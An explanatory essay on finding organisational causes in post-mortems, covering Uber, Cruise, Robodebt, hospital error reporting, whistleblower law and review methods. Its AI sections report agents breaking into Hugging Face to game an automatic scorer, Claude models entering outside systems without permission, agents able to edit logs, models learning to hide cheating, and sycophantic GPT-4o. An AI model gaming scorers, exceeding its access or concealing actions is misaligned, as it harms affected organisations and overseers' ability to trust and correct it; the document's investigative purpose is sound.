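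Robodebt meets all three requirements. Uber's removal of the second operator comes close, but nobody can be sure that a colleague would have kept the driver off her phone. As an explanation for Adam Raine's death, GPT-4o's shortened tests in 2024 don't meet the third requirement, because they looked for catastrophic risks. In the Hugging Face case, there were emails about release dates and monitors were missing, but the link between the two is an inference.

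The test is strict enough that it will miss some real cases. Managers can give instructions by telephone, and a team that expects a refusal may never ask for more time, so there would be no document to find. A claim that fails for this reason is unproven but may still be true. Testimony can partly make up for missing documents if people give it separately and agree on dates and details. It is much weaker when managers and workers contradict each other, as they did after the loss of *Columbia*.

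## Why do warnings from staff go unheeded?

Some of the best evidence about these failures comes from warnings written beforehand. Robbie Miller emailed Uber's managers five days before the fatal crash, government lawyers questioned income averaging before Robodebt began, and two OpenAI employees wrote to executives months before the break-in at Hugging Face. All three warnings reached someone with the authority to act.

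Warnings from staff are often based on judgement because an employee has noticed a problem before anyone has measured it. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off were right, but they had only an impression, and the test results were good. An employee who waits for firmer evidence may not get it until after the launch.

The person who receives the warning is often also responsible for the deadline. Miller wrote to the head of Uber's self-driving unit, who reportedly wanted to show the chief executive an impressive number of miles. Even an honest manager who knows the consequences of a delay and will have to explain it may ask for a little more proof than someone without a deadline would.

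Employees also have reasons to keep quiet. If a company delays a launch because of a warning and finds no problem, colleagues remember who gave the warning. Saying nothing is safer for the employee, because usually nobody else knows what they noticed.

### More errors in better-led units

The Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson found more drug errors in better-led hospital teams, the opposite of what she had expected, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper of the same name. She studied eight randomly chosen units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days that had harmed a patient or could have done so. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors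 and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit and its nurse manager.

Units that rated their manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.74, where 1 would be an exact match. Edmondson argued that this was because staff in these units were more willing to reveal mistakes. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error rates, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

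The correlation with coaching also depended on how investigators had learned of the errors. It was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, which could easily be chance, for errors that also appeared in the charts. One would expect this difference if good managers mainly affected reporting. Still, eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson accepted that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected.

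Her result makes incident counts hard to interpret. Suppose one AI developer has 40 incidents in a year and its staff report a quarter of them, while another has 20 and its staff report 80%. The records will show 10 incidents at the first company and 16 at the second, so the company with twice as many incidents looks safer. When OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September 2026, outsiders learned both that more had gone wrong and that the company had been looking for problems. If a manager sets a target of fewer incidents, staff may just report fewer of them.

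### Later evidence on silence

Later research has produced mixed results. The review *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* describes a survey of 576 nurses at two South Korean hospitals. Better communication within a team was associated with higher odds of reporting errors, but four other aspects of teamwork, including leadership, showed no clear link. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery et al., 2025) reviewed nine studies of whether patients are safer where staff feel able to speak up. Five found a significant relationship, all with qualifications. One difficulty was that a low number of reports can mean either that staff made few errors or that they were afraid to report them.

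Another review, *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, seems to contradict Edmondson, because four of its six studies of medication errors linked better safety attitudes to fewer errors. The results can both be true, since a good manager may reduce the number of mistakes and also increase the share that people report. Which effect is visible then depends on how errors are counted. Some of the four studies relied on nurses' own accounts of their errors, so they share the problem Edmondson identified.

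Production pressure can suppress warnings as well as tests, so fear is not the only cause of silence. Anita Tucker, working with Edmondson, observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals chosen for their good nursing. Each nurse met a problem, such as a missing drug or missing supplies, about once an hour. The nurses handled 93% of these problems with a quick fix, such as borrowing supplies from the next unit. In only 7% of cases did they tell anyone who might have been able to prevent a repeat. They had little time to do more, because the hospitals employed just enough nurses to keep up with routine work.

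### How often must a warning be right?

Miller's email became public because of what happened five days after he sent it. Journalists have little reason to publish warnings that came before uneventful launches, so nobody knows how many such warnings there were. A large developer cannot stop for every concern, and its managers have to decide which ones to act on before they know which are justified.

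Suppose a week's delay costs *C*, and launching with the fault would cause harm worth *H*. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is right, and *q* the probability that a week is long enough to find and repair the fault. The delay is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/(*qH*).

Suppose a week's delay costs $2 million and the failure would cause $100 million of harm. If a week is certain to be enough to fix the fault, the delay is worth it when the warning has at least a 2% chance of being right. If a week is enough only half the time, that rises to 4%. For a minor fault that would cause $5 million of harm, again with a week being enough half the time, it rises to 80%, so a manager would be right to reject most warnings of that kind.

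A company that delays for warnings that just meet the 2% threshold will find no problem 49 times out of 50, so an employee can give good warnings for years and still get a reputation for being wrong.

The threshold also depends on who pays for the harm. If the company expects to pay only $10 million of the $100 million, and its customers or the public bear the rest, a manager who counts only the company's money will delay only if the warning has at least a 20% chance of being right. That manager would reject a warning with a 10% chance, even though the expected harm would be five times the cost of the delay.

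Companies can also investigate a warning before deciding whether to delay. In an example with the same costs as before, two of 100 warnings are right. A quick check costs $50,000, catches 90% of the real faults and clears 90% of the false alarms. The company delays for a week only when the check indicates a problem, which happens about 12 times.

| Response to 100 warnings | Cost of checks and delays | Harm that remains | Total |
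|---|---|---|---|
| Launch every time | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Delay every time | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
| Check first | $28 million | $20 million | $48 million |

These figures are invented, but the check does not have to be very good to be useful. If it caught only 70% of the faults and cleared only 70% of the false alarms, the total would still be about $127 million. OpenAI could have run such a check in April 2025, because a test for sycophancy already existed, but Boisjoly could not have run one the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

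### Non-disparagement terms and the right to warn

An employee whose managers reject a warning may want to take it outside the company, but OpenAI's contracts used to discourage people who left from doing so. The company asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it or even mention the agreement, according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Those who refused risked losing all their equity. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public in May 2024.

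The next month, 13 people signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety call for right to warn*, they were 11 current and former OpenAI employees, one current Google DeepMind employee and one former one. About half of the signers stayed anonymous. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that they asked AI companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

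Platformer complained in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the whistleblowers called the company reckless but offered few details. The whistleblowers complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. Employees bound by such agreements may break their contract if they give details, but a warning without details is easy to dismiss.

Sharing details had already become an issue when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner that spring, a case discussed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. By his own account, the company objected to a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising concerns.

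### The dismissals of October 2026

A similar dispute began on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside groups OpenAI had asked to examine it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

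OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it told Forlini that there had been a pattern of misconduct. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to a statement in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not say publicly what any of the three had done, but it shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quoted the memo and reported OpenAI's claim that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

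The three researchers said the company had given them different reasons. Korbak was told, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Wang was told that she had opened an executive's email.

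Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and believed that senior people supported his work with other companies. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information.

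Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, and with whom. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, the other group examining the break-in. The setting could have hidden a leak, but many people use it routinely, and it does not show what anyone sent. The lawmakers also noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the two employees' earlier warnings about monitoring when it answered a previous letter in August.

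Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI has a real interest in controlling confidential information, and employers often avoid giving details of a dismissal, but the company's account is too general to check. The researchers' account is more specific, though they have an obvious interest in the outcome.

The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. *Transformational Leadership and the Reporting of Patient Safety Events Among Emergency Nurses* describes the personal risk of reporting as "real or perceived", and either kind can keep someone quiet. Korbak and colleagues argued that everyone has to guess what is allowed if conduct that was normal a month earlier can suddenly lead to dismissal. They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

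The three also wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but nobody has published a measurement of this. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower development of the most advanced AI, so open disagreement was common that summer. A similar petition now might show whether that has changed, although people could also decline to sign for reasons other than fear.

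### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has since January 2026 protected employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

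Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously and must send them monthly updates on the company's response. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company, which holds the records, must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

The law leaves out many people who might notice a problem, including contractors and employees whose jobs do not involve catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A warning that a chatbot flatters people in distress would probably not meet that definition, and neither would the dosage error in the pharmacy example. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job who report a breach of the law,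 but skipping a test is often legal.

SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists or private evaluators. Korbak's conversations with METR would therefore not have counted as protected reports, even though OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate. The law also does not give employees the authority to stop a launch, and a company can investigate a report and still launch on schedule.

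## How should a review be run so that it finds organisational causes?

A warning that managers rejected before a failure is evidence for the post-mortem. Reviewers will find it only if they look beyond the faulty component and the last person who touched it. Even industries with decades of practice struggle to do this. According to the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), international regulators still want more rigorous analyses that uncover underlying causes.

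### Where the timeline starts

Most reviews begin with a list of what happened and when. A timeline takes little effort to make, and it rules out some explanations, because a decision cannot have caused something that came before it. It also shows what each person could have known at the time, which gives some protection against hindsight bias.

Where a review's timeline starts largely determines what reviewers can find. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, uses the Chernobyl explosion of 1986 as an example. The plant postponed a safety test by many hours, until late at night, to keep supplying power to factories that had end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The late shift did not recognise the hazard this created. A timeline that began with the late shift would list the operators' actions but not the quotas.

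A timeline also captures events better than conditions. Leveson, in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, asks which "event" in a chain could represent competitive pressure. A test team that has been too small for three years doesn't appear under any date. Reviewers can partly correct for this by adding decisions to the timeline, such as setting the launch date, cutting a post or signing a waiver.

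### Five whys and the root cause

In the "five whys", a team writes down the problem, asks why it happened, then asks why again of each answer, for about five rounds. The method takes an hour, needs no special training, and moves people past the first answer. However, NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends it only for a "very superficial review", not as a key technique for investigating incidents in complex systems.

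Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, noted that the World Health Organization and many other bodies promote the method, although its popularity does not rest on evidence that it works. He also objected that the number of whys is arbitrary and that people answer from "off-the-cuff deduction" instead of observation, according to ECRI's *Should We Be Asking “Why Aren’t We Questioning This Method?”* (2017). Teams also usually follow one answer at each step and drop the rest, so two teams can reach different causes for the same failure.

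Teams often call the last answer the root cause. Leveson considers this choice arbitrary, since every cause has causes of its own. She warns that people may use the choice to draw attention away from powerful interests. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's chief executive described a chain of events that a software fix could break. Leveson asked about competition with Airbus and the regulator's lack of resources. She acknowledged that she was speculating, because investigators had not yet published their reports. Hollnagel and Macleod (2019) argue in *The imperfections of accident analysis* that determining a cause is more a social process than a logical one and can never be completely free of bias.

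Some stopping points are still more useful than others. A review of the 737 MAX that stopped at the faulty sensor data would lead to a repair of one program, while a review that reached the approval process could affect later aircraft too. Every investigator has to stop somewhere, but can write down where and why, so that readers can tell whether the evidence ran out or the next question concerned the person who commissioned the review.

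### HFACS: four levels of cause

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is the aviation scheme that sorts causes into four levels. Applied to the death of Elaine Herzberg, it might look like this:

| Level | Example from Uber's test programme |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The operator watched a show on her phone |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | She was alone in the car, on a route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times |
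| Unsafe supervision | Supervisors rarely watched recordings of operators |
| Organisational influences | Uber had no safety division, and used one operator per car partly so that it could run more cars |

An investigator who has filled in only the first row can see that the other three are empty. Because everyone uses the same headings, researchers can also count causes across many accidents.

But after investigators label a cause "unsafe supervision", they still have to find out why Uber had so few supervisors. They may also disagree about where a decision belongs. Removing the second operator could go under supervision, as a badly planned operation, or under organisational influences. The top level is the organisation itself, so Arizona's weak oversight has no obvious place.

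HFACS grew out of the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. Kroll and colleagues criticise that model for treating failures as random. A deadline can weaken several layers at once. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of serious faults, so one in 1,000 gets past all three. If a deadline makes the team skip two checks in one release out of 20, the average across releases rises to about six in 1,000. An investigator who examined each check separately would miss most of the added risk.

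### CAST: what each controller knew

Leveson's method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. Anyone or anything responsible for keeping it within those limits counts as a controller, such as a pilot, a program, a manager or a regulator. For each controller, the investigator establishes its safety responsibilities, what it did that was unsafe, the false beliefs or incorrect data it acted on, and the circumstances that made its action seem reasonable.

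MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* uses an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, to examine the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the crew took off from the wrong runway, which was too short for the plane.

Nelson started with the pilots, who believed they were on the right runway. It was dark, they were short of sleep, and their chart did not show that construction had changed the route. They had also broken a rule against conversation unrelated to the flight. Nelson attributed that conversation to Comair's bankruptcy and the large pay cuts it wanted.

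He then asked why nobody in the control tower had stopped them. The controller was also tired, and was handling both the tower and the radar alone. The local managers had heard that two people should do this work but took it as a preference. Their requests for more staff had gone unanswered, and the overtime budget could not cover the shortage. The national body above them had given the two-person guidance only verbally, and believed that limiting overtime had nothing to do with safety. The analysis connects the wrong turn to the overtime budget by using each level of the organisation to help explain the one below.

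CAST is slow and needs access to people at every level. Investigators also have to reconstruct what people believed, often from interviews with people who now know the outcome. CAST doesn't rank its findings. The Comair analysis includes both the chart and the overtime budget, though a second controller might not have noticed the aircraft either. Reviewers still need something like NASA's test of whether correcting a factor would have prevented the failure. Wide use is no better evidence for CAST than it was for the five whys, though Leveson points out that many industries use her tools.

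### Blameless review and its critics

Software operators usually combine a blameless review with one of these methods. The people involved describe what they saw and did, and the writer refers to them by role, such as "the on-call engineer". If someone typed the wrong command, the team asks why the system accepted it. The team then agrees on repairs and gives each one an owner.

MIT OpenCourseWare warns that listing what people should have done does not explain what they did. For instance, "Staff failed to stop the run on 27 June" is a judgement that leaves out what OpenAI's responders knew and what authority they had.

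Critics object that this generosity can also protect senior managers. If an engineer's mistake was reasonable given the workload, the manager can say the workload was reasonable given the budget, and the executive can say the budget was reasonable given the competition, so nobody is held responsible. Impersonal wording makes this easier, because "the team lacked capacity" may mean that a particular executive turned down three requests for staff.

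The usual reply separates individual error from accountability for resources. According to Kroll and colleagues, organisations with good safety records make many people responsible for safety but are clear about who is accountable for decisions. An engineer who misreads an alert at night is working with the time, tools and colleagues that others provided. An executive who decides how many people will read alerts usually has more time to think and more options. The review can name the position responsible for that staffing decision and require whoever holds it to explain the decision and report what has changed, without treating the decision as misconduct.

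This distinction also counteracts the tendency to blame the person closest to the accident. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs responsibility for the failure of a larger system, and give the Uber driver as an example. But blaming an executive instead would leave the analysis incomplete. *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* says that finding an error by "any other human" is only a beginning, so reviewers should also ask why the decision made sense to the executive.

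Blameless reviews are limited because they assume good faith. Officials withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman examining Robodebt, and a review that presumed they meant well would have been poorly suited to discovering this.

### The GPT-4o update, analysed twice

The choice of method can change the remedy, as OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 illustrates. A team using the five whys might produce this:

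1. Why did ChatGPT flatter people? Changes in training had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.
2. Why did OpenAI release the update? Its prepared tests and its trial with users gave good results.
3. Why were the results good? None of the tests measured sycophancy.
4. Why did none of them measure it? Research on related problems had not yet become part of the launch process.
5. Why not? OpenAI has not explained.

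The analysis ends at a missing test. Adding that test would help against the same fault, but the next update might have a different one. OpenAI concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything".

A CAST analysis begins with the limit that OpenAI had to enforce, roughly that it should not release a model whose behaviour could harm its users. The investigator then considers each group that was supposed to enforce this limit.

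| Group | Responsibility | What it did | What it knew or believed | Why that may have made sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineers | Improve the model within OpenAI's published rules | Combined several changes | Each change had looked beneficial | They normally tested small changes separately, then combined them |
| Designers of launch tests | Detect harmful behaviour | Included no sycophancy test | The main dangers were malicious users and high-stakes questions | OpenAI was not focusing on people who sought personal advice |
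| Expert testers | Judge how the model behaved in use | Said it felt slightly off | They had an impression but no measurement | The process did not require one |
| People who approved the launch | Decide whether to release | Released it | Users liked it, and some testers had doubts | OpenAI expected a fairly subtle update |
| Product leaders | Set goals for ChatGPT | Gave weight to return visits, according to employees | Not public | Not public |

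The important finding is that a failed safety evaluation could block the release, but no formal rule treated bad model behaviour as a reason to stop it. The people who approved the launch could still have withheld it because of the testers' doubts, and OpenAI says it considered this. Without such a rule, they had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable numbers.

OpenAI already had evaluations for deception and hallucination (making things up), but it used them more to track progress than to block launches. If it had added a sycophancy test and used it the same way, the approvers might have seen a bad score and released the update anyway. The remedy therefore has to establish how much weight test results carry in launch decisions, as well as add the missing test.

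A careful team could reach the same conclusion with the five whys by answering the second question differently. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the user trial than to its testers, and asking "why" again leads to the rules for blocking a launch. OpenAI got that far in its own post-mortem, where it promised to let behaviour problems block a launch. But CAST makes the testers and the approvers harder to overlook because each has a row. An investigator can also use the gaps in the last row to decide whom to interview next.

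### Questions that bring out pressure

"Were you under pressure?" is a poor question. After the loss of *Columbia*, managers said no and workers said yes. Reviewers get better answers by asking about dates, money and authority, because they can compare the answers with documents:

- **Who set the launch date, when, and for what reason?** Reviewers should check whether anyone had estimated the time needed for testing by then.
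- **What did the team cut, shorten or postpone to meet it?** Comparing the first test plan with the tests that people actually ran gives an answer that doesn't depend on memory.
- **Who could have moved the date, and did anyone ask them to?** If nobody asked, the reason may be fear, or a previous refusal.
- **What was the budget for checking?** This includes staff and computing time as well as money. A constant budget is a cut for each release if the number of releases doubles.
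- **Did anyone change the standard after seeing a result?** Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank which found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. Its risk department responded by changing assumptions in the model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

Questions about schedule and budget are easy to leave out. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that investigators ask whether a company ignored warnings from its tests and whether human oversight was working. They rightly cite aviation, where investigators study maintenance schedules and training. But none of their suggested questions mentions a launch date or a budget, so an investigator could find that oversight had failed but miss that nobody had funded it.

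Reviewers should also ask the same questions of a team whose launch went well, because pressure that both teams faced cannot by itself explain why only one launch failed.

### What is different about AI

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may not produce the same failure twice. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports record the exact version of the model and settings such as the random seed, a number that lets engineers repeat the same random choices. Without these, investigators need many attempts to reproduce a failure. A few clean reruns after a repair, like a few trouble-free releases, are weak evidence that a rare fault is absent. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 clean reruns in a row.

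The system may also change before the review ends. QCon San Francisco's *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026) notes that developers update models, rewrite instructions, and give agents new tools and permissions. Logs may be deleted too. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. If OpenAI had applied a 30-day limit to its internal tests, its records of the first message-board sighting, around 26 May, would have been deleted just before the alert of 27 June. Developers therefore need to preserve the logs, the model and the surrounding software as soon as they notice something odd, before they know whether it matters.

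Organisational findings stay useful longer than findings about a particular model. A company may replace a model within months but keep the same approval procedure and the same people setting deadlines, so a review that comes too late to help fix one model can still help with the next.

An agent may also have altered the evidence. An agent with administrator control of a server, as OpenAI's agents had before the Hugging Face break-in, could edit or delete the logs stored there. It is safer to send a record of each action to a system the agent cannot reach. Investigators can then compare that record with the model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues warn that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Penalising a model in training for writing about cheating can make this worse, because it may learn to cheat without writing about it.

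Sometimes the cause lies in training data that a different team prepared months before the incident. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The AI Incident Database attributed this to "distributional bias", but fuller records might show, for example, that the company had given its human raters poor instructions. A reviewer could then ask who wrote the instructions, how many raters there were, and how long they had for each answer. Proving the link is harder because it may require retraining a model on different data, which for a large model could cost more than the rest of the review.

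Ezell and colleagues want developers to record changes to training data, feedback, training methods and software for every new version. These records would help reviewers find technical causes, but to find organisational causes they also need staffing plans, rejected budget requests and the reasons for waivers. Kroll and colleagues note that software tools automatically save each version of a program, while the decisions behind it are recorded, at best, in scattered documents. A reviewer may find the line of code that changed, but not who agreed to release it without a test or what that person had been told.

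## Who should investigate, and what should be made public?

Questions about deadlines and budgets are useful only if the investigator can obtain the emails and staffing plans needed to answer them. That access depends largely on who investigates and on what terms, as four examples show.

| Example | Who set the scope | Access | Time to publication | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
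| Company's own review: OpenAI on the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Whatever records it had kept | 37 days after it learned of its role | OpenAI |
| Hired lawyers: Quinn Emanuel on Cruise | The client | More than 200,000 documents and 88 people | Under four months after the crash | The client |
| Invited outsiders: METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with the investigators | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers | Four weeks after agreeing terms | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact |
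| State body: the NTSB on Uber's test car | The NTSB | Whatever it could compel | 20 months after the crash | The NTSB |

### What a company misses when it checks itself

The company can start investigating on the first day, but it searches where it expects to find something. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. It relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, preparing transcripts for an outside review by METR led Anthropic to find a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January.

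People with no inside access can sometimes add to a company's account. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses public records from a web security service to show that AI agents had been misusing the service since at least 6 March, 11 weeks before the first sighting in OpenAI's timeline. The researchers linked only some of this activity to OpenAI's agents, so the 6 March activity may not belong in OpenAI's account.

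Public bodies have the same conflict of interest when their own tests go wrong. Agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing took malicious actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute told GitHub before publishing an account of what happened, and planned an independent review by METR. The institute and METR were still working out the review's scope.

### Cruise and its lawyers

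On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, knocking her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

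Cruise's staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it to the officials. The staff planned to play a video without explaining it, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the end clearly. Cruise gave reporters a clip that stopped before the dragging. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision.

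California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In December Cruise dismissed nine senior staff and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, dealt mainly with what the company had told officials, while the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical cause. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of Cruise's duty to be open with the government and the public. The report is harsh even though Cruise paid for it, and it describes organisational causes that Exponent could not have found by analysing the software.

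On the most damaging question, though, the lawyers were lenient, writing that the evidence did not establish that leaders or employees had meant to deceive regulators. Ten months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The two conclusions don't strictly contradict each other, because the lawyers were judging individuals on the evidence so far and the prosecutors had charged the company. However, the prosecutors could also threaten Cruise with a trial, which the lawyers could not do.

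Cruise also paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The three payments total about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi service. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, and did not mention the crash. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more than the fines, since it never again carried paying passengers in driverless cars.

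### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms on which OpenAI let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies ways of keeping AI under control. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

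The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what their instructions were, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. None of the questions was about a person. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs, and how training had produced the behaviour. The official period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later.

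Even within that scope, the investigators had trouble getting complete evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the agents that attacked were over-represented. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set, and they substantially revised their account. If they had left after the two days originally planned, they would have published a worse report.

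Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Wijk and colleagues also had too much material to read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had made up about 5% of the attackers. They caught the model making errors and siding with the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had deceived them.

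OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. In return, the investigators could state at the top of their report whether they thought anything important was missing. Without this modest right, readers cannot tell whether a report is complete or censored.

The inquiry was still useful. OpenAI had first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. This finding suggests a different fix, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for breaking in.

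Two of METR's reviews of Anthropic show that reviewers with more access can end up publishing less of what they find. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

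### What METR asked for

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for much deeper inquiries. METR wants companies to log every case in which an agent acts against its users' intentions, and wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

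The investigators would first find out which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training, for instance by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

To investigate, METR wants to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier cases. The most thorough investigation would include retraining a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests starting with a narrower one to establish basic facts.

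At OpenAI, the investigators got the transcripts and the interviews, but not the models or the training data. Even the full proposal is mainly about why a model misbehaved. An investigator with all the access on METR's list might still never see the email in which an executive refused to delay a test.

### The case for legal powers

A state body can demand a company's emails. In transport investigations, the US National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers and operators contribute engineers and information, because they know their own machines best, but it writes the analysis itself. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in Fortune (2026) that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash inquiry as OpenAI had. The magazine called for a regulator that could compel AI companies to turn over evidence.

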